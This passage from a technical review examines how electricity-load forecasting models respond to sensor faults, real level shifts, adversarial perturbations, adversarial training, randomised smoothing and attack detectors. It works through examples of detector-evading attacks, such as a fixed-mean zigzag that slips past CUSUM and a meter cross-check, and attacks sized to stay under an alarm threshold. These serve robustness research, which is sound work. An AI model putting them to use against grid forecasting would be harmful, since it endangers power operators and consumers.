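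The figures are for each model's worst fault, so they don't isolate how RevIN handles offsets. Frozen readings may be a larger part of the problem. If a sensor sticks at the evening peak for most of the window, the window's mean is too high and its spread is far too small, and RevIN applies that mean and spread to the forecast.

Three training methods had more selective effects. Two of them reduced degradation on the pollution and wind data: adversarial training with PGD, which trains a model on windows that PGD has altered, and randomised training, which adds random noise to the training inputs. Noise was the fault that hurt most models on those datasets, so randomised training had the advantage of using inputs similar to the test. The PGD result is more interesting because PGD perturbations were not designed to resemble sensor noise.

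Neither method helped in the same way on the traffic data, where frozen and missing readings did the most damage. PGD training reduced the error both with and without faults, but the ratio of error with faults to error without them grew. Fault augmentation, which trains on the seven extra faults, did reduce degradation on this data. One of those faults is bursts of lost readings, which resemble the most damaging faults in the traffic data. On the pollution and wind data, fault augmentation reduced degradation with some seeds and increased it with others.

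An ensemble, which combines the forecasts of several models, reduced error most dependably, though its gains were small. On the traffic data, it lowered the clean MSE by 0.017 and the MSE under the worst fault by 0.037. For this kind of fault, robust training seems to help mostly against changes that resemble the ones a model was trained on. The experiment did not include attacks, so it can't show whether the models trained with PGD would also resist PGD attacks.

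### Level shifts that last for hours

TSRBench, a benchmark that Windmann and colleagues cite as earlier work, includes a fault called "level shift". Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) introduced the benchmark in *Local Geometry Attention for Time Series Forecasting Under Realistic Corruptions*. It corrupts a whole stored series rather than one window at a time, so the false values are consistent over time.

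According to the *TSRBench* documentation, the program places the shifts at random times with a Poisson process and draws each duration from a geometric distribution. It sets their size with extreme value theory, which estimates the size of rare extreme values in a series. The mildest of five levels uses a threshold that the series should exceed about once in 625 readings. The most severe uses one that it should exceed once in 10,000 readings, or about once in 14 months of hourly data. By default, half of the shifts go up and half go down.

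| Level | Average duration (steps) | Shifts per year of hourly data | Share of time affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildest) | 6 | about 18 | about 1% |
| 3 | 12 | about 35 | about 5% |
| 5 (severest) | 15 | about 70 | about 12% |

The last two columns, which follow from the documented settings, show that these level shifts are temporary. In hourly data the load appears to jump, stays at the new level for an average of 6 to 15 hours, depending on the severity, and jumps back. The test is therefore closer to a meter fault that lasts an afternoon than to a lasting change in demand, such as the opening of a factory. In a window of 96 readings, such a shift normally changes the shape as well as the level, so the guarantee that normalisation gives for a complete shift doesn't apply.

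The documentation doesn't specify whether the target values should come from the original file or the corrupted one. If they come from the original, the target doesn't shift, and a model should ignore the shift in its input, as in SensorFault-Bench. If they come from the corrupted file, a shift that starts just before the forecast continues into the target for a few hours, and a model is right to follow it briefly. That file would also contain shifts that begin after the forecast is made, which no model could predict, so the score would combine avoidable and unavoidable errors.

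Kim, Park and colleagues built the benchmark alongside a new kind of attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to weight earlier readings for each forecast. Their version uses the local shape of the series to learn how to measure the distance between readings. In their experiments, it lost less accuracy than either a transformer or a linear model. This is encouraging, but the same group designed both the test and the winning model, and Windmann and colleagues did not include the method in their comparison.

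### Load histories multiplied at random

Another line of research studies deliberate tampering that is not tailored to the forecasting model. Luo, Hong and Fang published an early benchmark in 2018. They multiplied past loads by random factors drawn from a normal or uniform distribution and tested four load forecasting methods. Support vector regression was the most robust, closely followed by ordinary linear regression, while a neural network and a fuzzy regression did worse. None of the four gave satisfactory forecasts when the tampering was large.

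These are not adversarial perturbations in the sense of this reference, because the factors do not depend on the model. *A robust support vector regression model for electric load forecasting* (Luo, Hong and colleagues, 2022) forecasts load from temperature, the hour, the day of the week, the month and a long-term trend, but not from recent loads. False loads can therefore do damage only when someone trains or retrains the model, by distorting the relationship it fits. In NIST's terms, this is closer to poisoning than to evasion.

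A simple example shows why the share of altered data matters. Suppose a model learns the typical load for an hour from past readings near 1,000 MW, and an attacker multiplies 40 percent of them by 1.3. Least-squares regression, which behaves like an average, would learn 1,120 MW. L1 regression, which minimizes absolute errors and behaves like a median, would learn about 1,048 MW if the genuine readings have a standard deviation of 50 MW. That is still nearly 5 percent too high, and once more than half the readings are false, the median is one of them. Luo and colleagues report that L1 regression and a related method from 2019 could not forecast accurately when an attack affected more than 40 percent of the data.

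Luo and colleagues' own method gives each past reading a weight between 0 and 1. It fits an L1 regression, measures how far each reading lies from the fit, and lowers the weight quickly the further that distance is from the typical distance. If the typical distance is 20 MW and usually varies by 10 MW, a reading 300 MW from the fit gets a weight near zero, and one 30 MW away gets 0.37. A reading exactly on the fitted line gets only 0.14, because its distance of zero is also 20 MW from the typical distance. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that genuine readings may receive low weights. In tests on data from a forecasting competition and from New England, with most of the load history raised or lowered, the method was more accurate than both earlier robust regressions. It still relies on the first L1 fit, which can fit the false readings if they are consistent with one another.

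Song and Wang (2025), in *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection*, estimate the tampering in each training value and the model's weights together. Their procedure leaves a reading unchanged if its distance r from the fit is below a threshold √δ. Above the threshold, it treats all but δ/r of the distance as tampering, so larger falsifications have less influence on the model. With a threshold of 50 MW, a reading 100 MW from the fit keeps an influence of 25 MW, and one 500 MW away keeps 5 MW. Song and Wang report that this method made load forecasts substantially more robust to data attacks.

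Song and Wang's method assumes that every false value has a larger error than any genuine one. That is reasonable for loads multiplied by 1.3, but a perturbation within the ordinary scatter of the data violates the assumption, and the method would leave it in place. Robust regression of this kind therefore protects best against tampering that doesn't resemble normal data.

### When the load itself moves

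The weights that suppress false readings can also suppress true ones. When governments closed offices, schools and factories in 2020, electricity demand fell in many countries within days. If a lockdown cut a load of 1,000 MW by 15 percent, a regression on weather and calendar would forecast 150 MW too much until someone retrained it. Retraining with Luo and colleagues' weights might not help for months, because years of older data would dominate the fit. The few weeks of new readings would lie 150 MW from that fit, so the method would give them low weights, as if they had been tampered with.

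A model that reads recent loads and normalises each window would behave very differently. After 96 hours, its whole window would be 15 percent lower, and so would its forecast. But lockdowns also changed when people used electricity during the day, and normalisation does not correct a wrong daily pattern. Such events test models on a real shift, with the true outcome on record. *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (2026) points out that tests comparing one period with another cannot repeat the same shift at a greater severity. We have no record of how 2020 would have looked with twice the drop in demand, or with lower readings but unchanged demand.

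Windmann and colleagues' scores exclude real shifts for the same reason, since recorded data don't show what the load would have been if a new factory had opened. Adding 100 MW to both the input window and the future load is easy, but a model with instance normalisation passes that test by construction. The scores also exclude adversarial attacks, which would corrupt different windows for each model. A model that blocks gradients, as the original Chronos does, might then score well only because the search for an attack failed.

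*DBCM* (2026) uses TTFBench, a benchmark that adds trends, seasonal waves, sudden regime changes and random noise to the test series but leaves the training and validation data unchanged. The input windows and the targets both come from the altered series, so a model should follow all of these changes except the noise. The study tests a form of test-time adaptation, which keeps adjusting a model after deployment. The adaptation lowered the average MSE from 0.407 to 0.383 for DLinear (about 6 percent) and from 0.400 to 0.378 for FreTS (about 5 percent). These averages combine every kind of injected change, so the gain on sudden shifts alone could be larger or smaller.

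This kind of adaptation treats incoming readings as correct. If a meter read 100 MW too high for several weeks, the model would adapt to the false level just as it would to a real one. TTFBench contains no such false offset, so it would not penalise the model for this.

Ekstrand, Taghiyarrenani and Nowaczyk (2025) argue in *Contrastive Time Series Forecasting with Anomalies* that standard models either overreact to brief anomalies or miss lasting changes. To address both problems, they add a term to the training loss meant to teach a model when to respond to an anomaly and when to ignore it. Such a model can learn that an isolated spike rarely lasts, but however it is trained, it can't distinguish a real step from a false one that produces the same 96 readings.

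## Paired tests that separate the two kinds of robustness

The experiments described so far used different models, data and sizes of change, so they can't show whether one model both follows a real level shift and withstands an attack. To test this, a researcher has to apply a level shift and an attack to the same input windows of the same model, with the same limit on how far any reading may move. Six changes are enough to tell the main possibilities apart.

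### Six changes with one limit

In this example, the three-reading forecaster with weights of 1.5, −0.9 and 0.4 receives three readings of 1,000 MW, so it forecasts 1,000 MW. The load would also have been 1,000 MW. No reading may move by more than 100 MW.

| Change | Latest reading, one before, two before (MW) | Forecast moves by (MW) | True load moves by (MW) | Error (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
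| Real level shift | +100, +100, +100 | +100 | +100 | 0 |
| False offset | +100, +100, +100 | +100 | 0 | 100 |
| Random noise | +100 or −100, at random | 179 up or down (RMS) | 0 | 179 (RMS) |
| Optimised perturbation | +100, −100, +100 | +280 | 0 | 280 |
| The same, shuffled | −100, +100, +100 or +100, +100, −100 | −200 or +20 | 0 | 200 or 20 |
| Optimised, mean kept fixed | +100, −100, 0 | +240 | 0 | 240 |

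The real shift and the false offset give the model identical input windows, so the two tests together measure only the share of a level change that the model passes on to its forecast, which is 100 percent here. No model can get both cases right, so a large error in one of them is not in itself a fault.

The false offset and the optimised perturbation both move every reading by the full 100 MW. The error grows from 100 to 280 MW only because the shape of the optimised perturbation is fitted to the model's weights. An attacker who keeps the window's mean fixed can still cause an error of 240 MW, so only 40 MW of the error depends on changing the level. Comparing the window's average with a second meter would not reveal this fixed-mean attack.

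Random noise shows whether the model is sensitive to any change of this size or only to well-chosen ones. Shuffling the attack's changes is a stricter control because it keeps their exact sizes and mean and destroys only their order. However, Zhang and colleagues found that the readings closest to the forecast were consistently the most vulnerable. If an attack puts its largest changes there, shuffling weakens it partly by moving those changes to older readings that matter less. Shuffling within short blocks, such as six hours, mostly avoids this.

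Three readings are too few to show how much the effects of noise and an attack can differ, because one random draw in four moves the forecast by the full 280 MW. Suppose instead that a forecaster has 96 weights, 53 of +0.1 and 43 of −0.1. The weights sum to 1, so this forecaster also follows a level shift exactly.

| Change of up to 100 MW per reading | Forecast moves by (MW) |
|---|---|
| Level shift or offset | 100 |
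| Random noise (RMS) | 98 |
| Optimised perturbation | 960 |
| The same, shuffled (RMS) | 98 |
| Optimised, mean kept fixed | 860 |

The optimised perturbation has almost ten times the effect of either offsets or noise on this model, so anyone who tested it with only those two would wrongly conclude that it never amplifies an error.

For a deep network, the researcher finds the optimised perturbation by following the gradient. For the fixed-mean version, the researcher also subtracts the perturbation's average after each step and then clips the perturbation to the limit, repeating these two operations until the average is zero and the perturbation stays within the limit. If the windows overlap, the researcher should apply all six changes to one continuous record.

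The real shift needs the most care because a model with instance normalisation passes automatically if the whole window has shifted. A harder version starts the shift partway through the window. In the worked example, the forecast is then wrong by 50 MW one hour after the shift, 40 MW after two hours and not at all after three. Recorded shifts, such as those during the 2020 lockdowns, are a useful supplement because they also change the daily pattern.

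### What the combinations mean

| Pattern of results | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Follows real shifts, fails under the fixed-mean attack | The model handles level well but overreacts to shape, as in the worked example |
| Follows real shifts, and the optimised attack does no more harm than an offset | The attacker can do little except imitate an offset; trusted information about the level would help |
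| Withstands every attack but does not follow real shifts | The model makes little use of recent readings |
| Follows a completed shift but not one in progress | The model extrapolates the step or lags behind it |
| Shuffled perturbation does as much harm as the original | The order of the changes hardly matters, or the search found nothing better than chance |
| Noise or an offset does more harm than the optimised perturbation | The search failed, so the result is no evidence of robustness |

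A forecaster that averages the last three readings fits the second row. Its worst perturbation is a flat offset, which moves the forecast by 100 MW, and a fixed-mean perturbation doesn't move the forecast at all. A forecaster that returns the long-run average fits the third row.

Real models will fall between these patterns, so the ratios are more informative than assigning a model to one pattern. The optimised perturbation does 2.8 times as much damage as the offset in the small example and 9.6 times as much in the longer one.

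### Which parts researchers have run

Heinrich and colleagues compared noise with an optimised attack under the same limit, and the effects on their model of German wind power differed sharply. Miermont and colleagues made a similar comparison on mobile network traffic. Windmann and colleagues tested offsets and noise but not attacks or real shifts, and Zhang and colleagues tested only attacks. None of these studies shuffled an attack, held its mean fixed, or compared it with a real level shift on the same model. The six-part test therefore combines existing methods with two added controls, and nobody has yet shown how well it works on a deep load forecaster.

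An early attempt to treat several kinds of change together came from Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*. They describe each test by two transformations, one of the input and one of the output:

f(T_X(x)) ≈ T_Y(f(x))

T_X is the change made to the readings, and T_Y is the change that should follow in the forecast. For a real shift, both add 100 MW. For the other five changes, T_Y leaves the forecast as it was.

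Yoon and colleagues applied the idea to adversarial perturbations and to what they call a time shift. Despite its name, the time shift is not a change of level. The window grows by one new reading, which an attacker has multiplied by some factor, and the new forecast should agree with the old one for the hours that both cover. They tested DeepAR, a recurrent network that forecasts a probability distribution by drawing sample paths. The table shows how far its forecasts of electricity consumption moved, as a percentage of the old forecast:

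| Newest reading | Standard model | Trained with noise |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| Twice the true value | 8.8% | 3.7% |
| Ten times the true value | 43.5% | 29.1% |

Training with noise made the forecasts much steadier when the new reading was false. But if consumption had really doubled, a forecast that moved by only 3.7 percent would have been badly wrong. Yoon and colleagues tested two changes, both of which a model should ignore, so a model that never responded to new readings would have scored perfectly on the time shift.

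### Conditions for a fair comparison

Each attacked error needs a clean error from the same time steps. INTARG's results lacked one, which made it impossible to tell how much error the attack had added. The subtraction can change a conclusion even when the clean error is small. Anand and Pappas trained three versions of a model for one customer's electricity consumption, each against a different kind of attack. The attacks on the finished models also differed in size, so they divided the MAE under attack by the size of the attack:

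| Attack used in training limited by | Attack size | Clean MAE (kW) | MAE under attack (kW) | MAE under attack ÷ size | Added MAE ÷ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm based on a neural network | 634 | 46.4 | 224.9 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Alarm based on forecast error | 236 | 46.2 | 107.9 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Size of the input change | 397 | 46.4 | 153.9 | 0.39 | 0.27 |

They conclude from the fifth column that training against the neural-network alarm made the model about 10 percent more robust than the usual method did, which limits the input change. In the last column, where the clean error is subtracted, the order reverses. This subtraction is approximate, because an attack's effect doesn't always add to the existing error. Still, the ranking depends on whether the clean error is subtracted, so it is weak evidence for a 10 percent gain.

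If all the attacks had the same budget in the same norm, there would be no need to divide by size. The choice of norm also affects the comparison. In the three-reading example, the fixed-mean perturbation has a Euclidean size of 141 MW, while the offset and the zigzag have a size of 173 MW. If the limit were instead a Euclidean size of 173 MW for every attack, the optimised perturbation would move the forecast by 311 MW and the fixed-mean one by 294 MW, a much smaller gap than under the limit per reading. Zhang and colleagues scale their limit to the variance of each window, so a window with half the spread gets a quarter of the budget. Under such a rule, forecasts for quiet nights could look more robust than those for busy days only because the attacker had a smaller budget.

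The tests also need more than one attack strength. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), a study of image classifiers, reports accuracy at five strengths. One network classifies 92 percent of unaltered images correctly, 80 percent when each pixel may change by 2 of 255 brightness levels, and 43 percent when each may change by 8. The corresponding result for a forecasting model would be a curve of error against attack strength for each of the six changes.

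A weak search is harder to notice than a wrong budget. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues on electricity data, a gradient attack (PGD) raised the error of TimeMoE, a pretrained forecaster, by 19 percent on average. SimBA, which tries random directions and keeps those that help, raised it by 37 percent. SimBA did more damage to TimeMoE than PGD on all eight datasets, so a test with PGD alone would have overstated TimeMoE's robustness. PGD was far stronger against TimesFM, however. Zhang and colleagues suspect that TimeMoE, which routes each input through a few specialised subnetworks, disrupts the gradient.

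Anand and Pappas report an even clearer case with daily births in the United States. PGD raised their model's MAE from 379.1 to only 379.5, while their other attack, which rescales the whole window and needs no gradient, raised it to 922.4. They present such results as a sign of how strong the simple attack is, but the results also show that PGD had stopped far short of the worst case. In the six-part test, this would be the pattern in the last row of the table above.

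Using several random starts, several step sizes and a gradient-free search reduces this risk. Testing perturbations made for another forecaster also helps, because if they do more damage than those made for the model under test, the direct search has failed. The attack must also account for any defence. For example, if the model averages its forecasts over random noise, the search should follow the gradient of that average. The search should start again with the new weights if the model has been retrained, since old perturbations may fail only because the weights have changed.

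Yearly averages can hide large errors in the hours that matter. If an attack adds 280 MW of error at the evening peak and 20 MW in every other hour, the daily average is only about 31 MW. A model's sensitivity to shape also varies between windows, and a real shift caused by winter heating may look different from one caused by summer air conditioning. Breaking results down by hour and season shows whether the model fails at particular times.

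### Adversarial training

Adversarial training tries to reduce a model's worst error by including attacks in the training data. In mathematical terms, it looks for the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. Anand and Pappas do this in five steps:

1. Train the model on clean data.
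2. Draw a batch of windows, 1,000 in their experiment on electricity consumption, or about 3 percent of the training data.
3. Compute a perturbation for each window against the current model.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce its error on the perturbed windows, with the true future load as the target.
5. Repeat from the second step, with new perturbations for the changed model.

In the small example, the zigzag raises the forecast to 1,280 MW, but the target is still 1,000 MW. If the model receives deviations from 1,000 MW as its inputs, a training step lowers the weights of 1.5 and 0.4 and raises the weight of −0.9, so all three move towards zero. With a limit of ε per reading, the error under the worst attack is

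|clean error| + ε × (sum of the absolute weights)

The absolute values of the example's weights sum to 2.8. Weights such as 0.9, 0 and 0.1 would reduce the sum to 1 and still follow a completed level shift exactly, though they might forecast ordinary days less well.

Other versions change the attack or the mix of data. *Learning Data-Driven Uncertainty Set Partitions for Robust and Adaptive Energy Forecasting* (2025) trains energy forecasters to cope with missing inputs. A greedy search finds a damaging combination of missing inputs for each training step and another for the validation data, so the validation error also reflects the worst case found. *Towards One-for-All Robustness* draws the attack strength at random during training and includes extra clean images. One increase in the share of clean images improved both a smaller and a larger network on clean images. Under the strongest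 attack, the same increase improved the smaller network but made the larger one slightly worse.

Anand and Pappas compared three models before and after adversarial training, using an alarm threshold to limit the attacks:

| Data | Clean MAE, before → after | MAE under attack, before → after | Added by the attack, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.01206 → 0.01274 | 0.06922 → 0.06549 | 0.05716 → 0.05275 |
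| River flow | 10.62 → 7.35 | 12.06 → 10.10 | 1.44 → 2.75 |
| US births | 379.1 → 366.1 | 380.3 → 367.2 | 1.2 → 1.1 |

The error under attack fell in all three cases, but for different reasons. On traffic, the attack added 8 percent less error and the clean error rose by 6 percent, which is the expected trade-off. On river flow, the model became much more accurate on clean data, but the attack added almost twice as much error as before. The original model may have needed more training. Fine-tuning a copy on clean data for just as long would show how much of the improvement came from training on the attacks.

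None of this shows how adversarial training affects the response to a real shift. It may weaken that response, because the permitted perturbations include a flat offset and training leaves the target unchanged. The model therefore learns to ignore the offset in some of the same input windows that a real shift would produce.

A simple case suggests that the size of the budget decides whether this does harm. Suppose that the load varies around its long-run average with a standard deviation of 200 MW and a normal distribution, and that the next hour's load always equals the latest reading. The model only has to choose what share a of each deviation from the average to pass on. If the attacker knows the true load, the error under the worst attack is

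(1 − a) × |deviation| + a × ε

Adversarial training minimises the average square of this error. For budgets up to about 160 MW, the best choice is a = 1, so the model follows real shifts fully. At 200 MW the best choice is 0.5, and from about 250 MW it is 0, so the model ignores the latest reading. Fre-CW's limit of a quarter of a standard deviation, or 50 MW here, would do no harm. A budget as large as the load's ordinary variation would make the model treat much of that variation as an attack.

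A model with instance normalisation always responds to a completed shift, whatever the budget, but it may respond more slowly to one in progress. A limit on Euclidean size favours small weights spread over many readings. In the small example, the extreme result is a model that averages all three readings, so its forecast moves by 33, then 67, then the full 100 MW after a 100 MW shift. A limit per reading doesn't favour spreading the weights, as long as no weight is negative.

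Real forecasters are more complicated, and experiments so far provide little evidence about them. Windmann and colleagues tested PGD training against sensor faults but not real shifts. A direct test would be to run the six changes on one model before and after adversarial training.

### Randomised smoothing and what a certificate covers

Randomised smoothing provides a guarantee that adversarial training lacks, since a stronger attack may still succeed against an adversarially trained model. It adds independent random noise to every reading, runs the model, repeats this many times and pools the forecasts. It works on a trained model without retraining. Yoon and colleagues developed it for forecasts of a single series, and *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2022) extended it to several series at once.

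The guarantee of Yoon and colleagues limits how far the smoothed forecast can move. They measure the movement by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average gap between the quantiles of two forecast distributions. For a very small perturbation, the movement per unit of Euclidean size is at most

(1/σ) ∫ φ(Φ⁻¹(G(r))) dr

Here σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, G(r) is the probability that the smoothed forecast is at most r, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. If the smoothed forecast is normal with standard deviation s, the expression simplifies to s/σ. So a forecast that varies little when the readings are noisy also can't move much under attack.

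Smoothing certifies a linear model without making it more robust, as the three-reading forecaster shows. Noise with a standard deviation of σ gives its forecast a standard deviation of 1.79σ, so the bound is 1.79 MW per MW, equal to the worst effect calculated earlier. But the noise averages out, leaving the mean forecast unchanged, so the zigzag still moves it by 280 MW. Smoothing can help only where the model is nonlinear, by averaging over sharp local changes in its response.

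The next table gives DeepAR's error for the first hour of the forecast, as a percentage of the true values. An attack of size 1.0 could change each of 96 readings by about 10 percent, and one of size 0.4 by about 4 percent.

| Data | Attack size | Standard | Smoothed | Trained with noise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | None | 7.1 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Electricity | 0.4 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 16.5 | 16.1 |
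| Electricity | 1.0 | 55.5 | 55.8 | 40.2 | 40.3 |
| Road traffic | None | 14.6 | 19.6 | 14.9 | 18.6 |
| Road traffic | 0.4 | 34.2 | 32.1 | 26.5 | 27.8 |
| Road traffic | 1.0 | 56.1 | 48.9 | 54.8 | 52.0 |

On electricity consumption, smoothing made almost no difference to the error under attack, while training with noise halved the error under the smaller attack. On road traffic, Yoon and colleagues smoothed with five times as much noise. Smoothing then reduced the error under the larger attack but raised the error on clean data by a third. Only the smoothed models have a guarantee, even though training with noise helped more on electricity.

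These figures are measured errors, and the guarantee can be much weaker. Suppose a model's forecasts always lie between 0 and 2,000 MW and the smoothing noise has a standard deviation of 100 MW. Since φ is never larger than 0.4, the bound is at most 8 MW per MW for any such model, even a badly behaved one. A false change of 100 MW to a single reading could then move the forecast by up to 800 MW and still satisfy the guarantee.

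The guarantee also compares the smoothed forecast under attack only with the smoothed forecast before the attack, so a forecast that was already wrong can stay just as wrong. In practice, the model can draw only a limited number of noisy forecasts (100 in the experiments), so its output approximates the smoothed forecast in the theorem.

The bound only limits how far the forecast can move, so it can't guarantee that the forecast follows a real level shift. A shift of 100 MW across 96 readings has a Euclidean size of 100 × √96, or about 980 MW. With a bound of 1.79 MW per MW, the forecast may move by up to about 1,760 MW in either direction. That range includes the right response, a rise of 100 MW, but also no response and a fall of 100 MW.

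The version of the theorem that holds for changes of any size also assumes that the probability of an extreme forecast has the same upper bound for every possible input. A model with instance normalisation doesn't meet this assumption, because its forecasts rise without limit as the readings do. Capping the forecast would meet it, but the model could not then follow real shifts beyond the cap.

A certified bound can be too strict. The forecast has to move by 100 MW to follow the shift across 96 readings, which is an input change of size 980, so the correct response is 0.102 MW per MW. Any certified bound below that value would prove that the model underreacts to real level shifts.

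## Detection experiments: telling a real change from a false one

Robustness tests examine a model using changes the researcher made, while a detector examines incoming data to help an operator decide whether to trust the data. The detector computes a score from the data and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

A detector can flag a change that doesn't harm the forecast and miss one that ruins it. How often it makes each error depends on what its score measures.

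### Four kinds of detector

| Detector | What the score measures | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Change-point test | Whether readings have moved to a new average level | Changes that average out |
| Forecast residual | The gap between a reading and the earlier forecast of it | Slow changes, and levels the forecaster has already adopted |
| Autoencoder | How badly a network rebuilds the window after compressing it | False windows that look like ordinary load |
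| Local geometry | How other windows are spread around this one inside the model | False windows in regions where genuine ones also look unusual |

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a classic change-point test. It adds up how far the readings x lie above their expected level μ, after subtracting an allowance k for normal variation, and never lets the sum fall below zero:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − μ − k)

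A second sum does the same for readings below the expected level. Suppose that the expected load is 1,000 MW, the allowance is 50 MW, and an alarm goes off when either sum exceeds 200 MW. In one case, the load really rises by 100 MW. In the other, the load stays at 1,000 MW, but the readings alternate between 1,100 and 900 MW. The forecasts come from the three-reading forecaster with weights of 1.5, −0.9 and 0.4.

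| Hour | Real shift: larger sum (MW) | Real shift: error of next forecast (MW) | Zigzag: larger sum (MW) | Zigzag: error of next forecast (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | +50 | 50 | +150 |
| 2 | 100 | −40 | 50 | −240 |
| 3 | 150 | 0 | 50 | +280 |
| 4 | 200 | 0 | 50 | −280 |
| 5 | 250 (alarm) | 0 | 50 | +280 |

CUSUM detects the real shift two hours after the forecast has become correct again. It never detects the zigzag, because each low reading cancels the high one before it. A threshold below 50 MW would catch the zigzag, but a single reading 100 MW above normal would then also set off the alarm. A false offset of 100 MW would produce the same sums as the real shift.

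Other tests share this blind spot with CUSUM. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that commonly used tests for a change in the distribution of a data stream can all fail to raise an alarm when the change follows certain patterns.

A residual detector gives almost the opposite result. If it compares each reading with the forecast made an hour earlier, the largest gap during the real shift is 100 MW, in the first hour. The zigzag produces a gap of 250 MW in the second hour and 380 MW from the fourth hour on. A threshold of 200 MW would flag the zigzag but not the shift. It would also miss a false offset, because the forecast adjusts to the false level within three hours.

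In *Characterizing Prediction Model Responses to Attack Inputs*, Madabhushi and Dewri measured how readily different networks' forecasts shift to a new level of consumption. They added up the minute-by-minute consumption of 114 apartments and trained five networks to forecast the next minute from the last 60. They then simulated an attacker who switches on many appliances at once, raising consumption by an average of 4 to 14 kW per apartment for two hours. Such an attack raises the actual load, so the shift in the data is real, though its cause is malicious.

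When an attack raised consumption, the forecasts of a simple feed-forward network, an LSTM and a GRU soon followed the new level, and their average residual during the attack stayed near zero. Two networks with convolutional layers, a TCN and a CNN-LSTM, followed it less closely, so their residuals grew with the size of the rise. After a sudden rise, the forecasts took one full input window to settle, whether that window was 30 or 120 minutes. When consumption rose gradually, none of the five networks gave a signal at the start.

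Madabhushi and Dewri recommend the networks that resist, since a large residual makes detection easier. But a model that stays near the old level after a genuine rise forecasts poorly, even though it gives a clear alarm, so an operator might do better to use one model for forecasting and another for checking. The separation between attack and normal periods may also be somewhat optimistic, because Madabhushi and Dewri chose the alarm thresholds that made the fewest mistakes in these same experiments.

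An autoencoder is a network that compresses a window into a few numbers and rebuilds the window from them. After training on normal data, it should rebuild ordinary windows well and strange ones badly. If it compressed each day into two numbers that came to represent the average level and the strength of the daily cycle, it could rebuild a day with a stronger cycle but not a zigzag. A real event that changes the daily pattern could also raise the reconstruction error.

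Detectors based on local geometry use the values the forecasting model computes internally. One measure, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), is how fast the number of neighbours around a window grows with distance. If doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours, the local dimension is 1, and if it quadruples the number, the dimension is 2. The detector relies on adversarial windows having different LID values from normal ones.

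### An attacker limited by an alarm

Most attacks in earlier sections had a limit on the size of the change. In April 2026, Anand and Pappas published experiments in which the attacker may make changes of any size, as long as the detector raises alarms no more often than it does on clean data. They consider this more realistic because a real attacker has to avoid detection and has no other reason to limit the size of the change. Their attacker knows the forecaster, the detector and its threshold.

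The model forecasts one customer's electricity consumption 12 hours ahead from the last 84 hours. Anand and Pappas tested two detectors with it. One is an autoencoder that compresses its input into two numbers, with a threshold that gives four or five false alarms a month. The other is a residual detector that measures the forecast error over the 12 hours, with a threshold that gives two or three false alarms a year.

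The previous section compared these two alarms. Under attack, the fine-tuned models' MAE rose from about 46 kW to 225 kW with the autoencoder and to 108 kW with the residual detector. The original model's MAE on clean data was 48.2 kW, and Anand and Pappas attribute the fine-tuned models' lower clean error to less overfitting. They don't report the original model's error under attack on this dataset, so it is unknown how much fine-tuning helped against the attack.

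Attacks that stayed below the autoencoder's threshold were 2.7 times as large as those that stayed below the residual detector's, so Anand and Pappas judge the detectors by error per unit of attack size. On that measure the autoencoder protects better (0.35, compared with 0.46). But the measure ignores how large a change each detector lets through, which matters to an operator because an attacker can make the largest change that goes undetected. The residual detector had less than half the total error and about a twentieth of the false alarms.

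The figure of 108 kW follows almost directly from the residual detector's threshold. The detector allows errors with a Euclidean norm of up to 400 kW over the 12 hours, which limits the MAE to 400 / √12 = 115 kW, and the attacks came close to that limit. A lower threshold would have reduced the possible damage but caused more false alarms.

This protection also comes late, because the detector in the experiment compares the forecast with the load that followed. The operator can calculate the full score only after the 12 hours are over. If the attacker also falsifies the later readings, the residual no longer measures the real forecast error.

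On the US daily births data, by contrast, attacks limited by an autoencoder raised the original model's MAE by only 0.3 percent. The autoencoder may have blocked almost all damaging changes, but the gradient search may also have stalled, as it did under the residual detector on the same data. Anand and Pappas do not report testing their more damaging rescaling attack against the autoencoder, so the 0.3 percent is weak evidence that the autoencoder works.

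### F1 scores when attacks are rare

Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues used an LID detector to judge how noticeable INTARG is, their attack that disturbs fewer than 10 percent of time steps. They report the F1 score, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of attacked steps that trigger an alarm. F1 is their harmonic mean, so it is low if either is low. These are the scores at the smallest budget, where the baseline is an attack that does not select its moments by the model's uncertainty:

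| Attack method | Household: INTARG | Household: baseline | Austin: INTARG | Austin: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.165 | 0.369 | 0.226 | 0.279 |
| BIM | 0.248 | 0.434 | 0.232 | 0.261 |
| NI-FGSM | 0.018 | 0.581 | 0.231 | 0.244 |

INTARG has the lower score in every row, and Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues conclude that selective attacks are harder to detect. But F1 depends heavily on how common attacks are. Take a detector that catches 80 percent of attacked steps and wrongly flags 20 percent of clean ones, and compare it with one that simply flags every step:

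| Share of steps attacked | F1, detector with 80% recall | F1, flagging every step |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.02 |

The first detector is equally good in all three rows. Its F1 falls because false alarms from the many clean steps outnumber the few correct alarms. A low F1 for a rare attack may therefore reflect many false alarms, even though the detector catches most of the attack.

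Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues say that the detector still catches a large fraction of FGSM and BIM attacks on the household data. That is possible with a score of 0.165, but they don't report recall or precision, which would settle it. The same claim can't be true for NI-FGSM, where the score is 0.018, if 10 percent of steps were attacked. Even with the largest possible number of false alarms, that score means the detector caught at most about 9 percent of the attacked steps.

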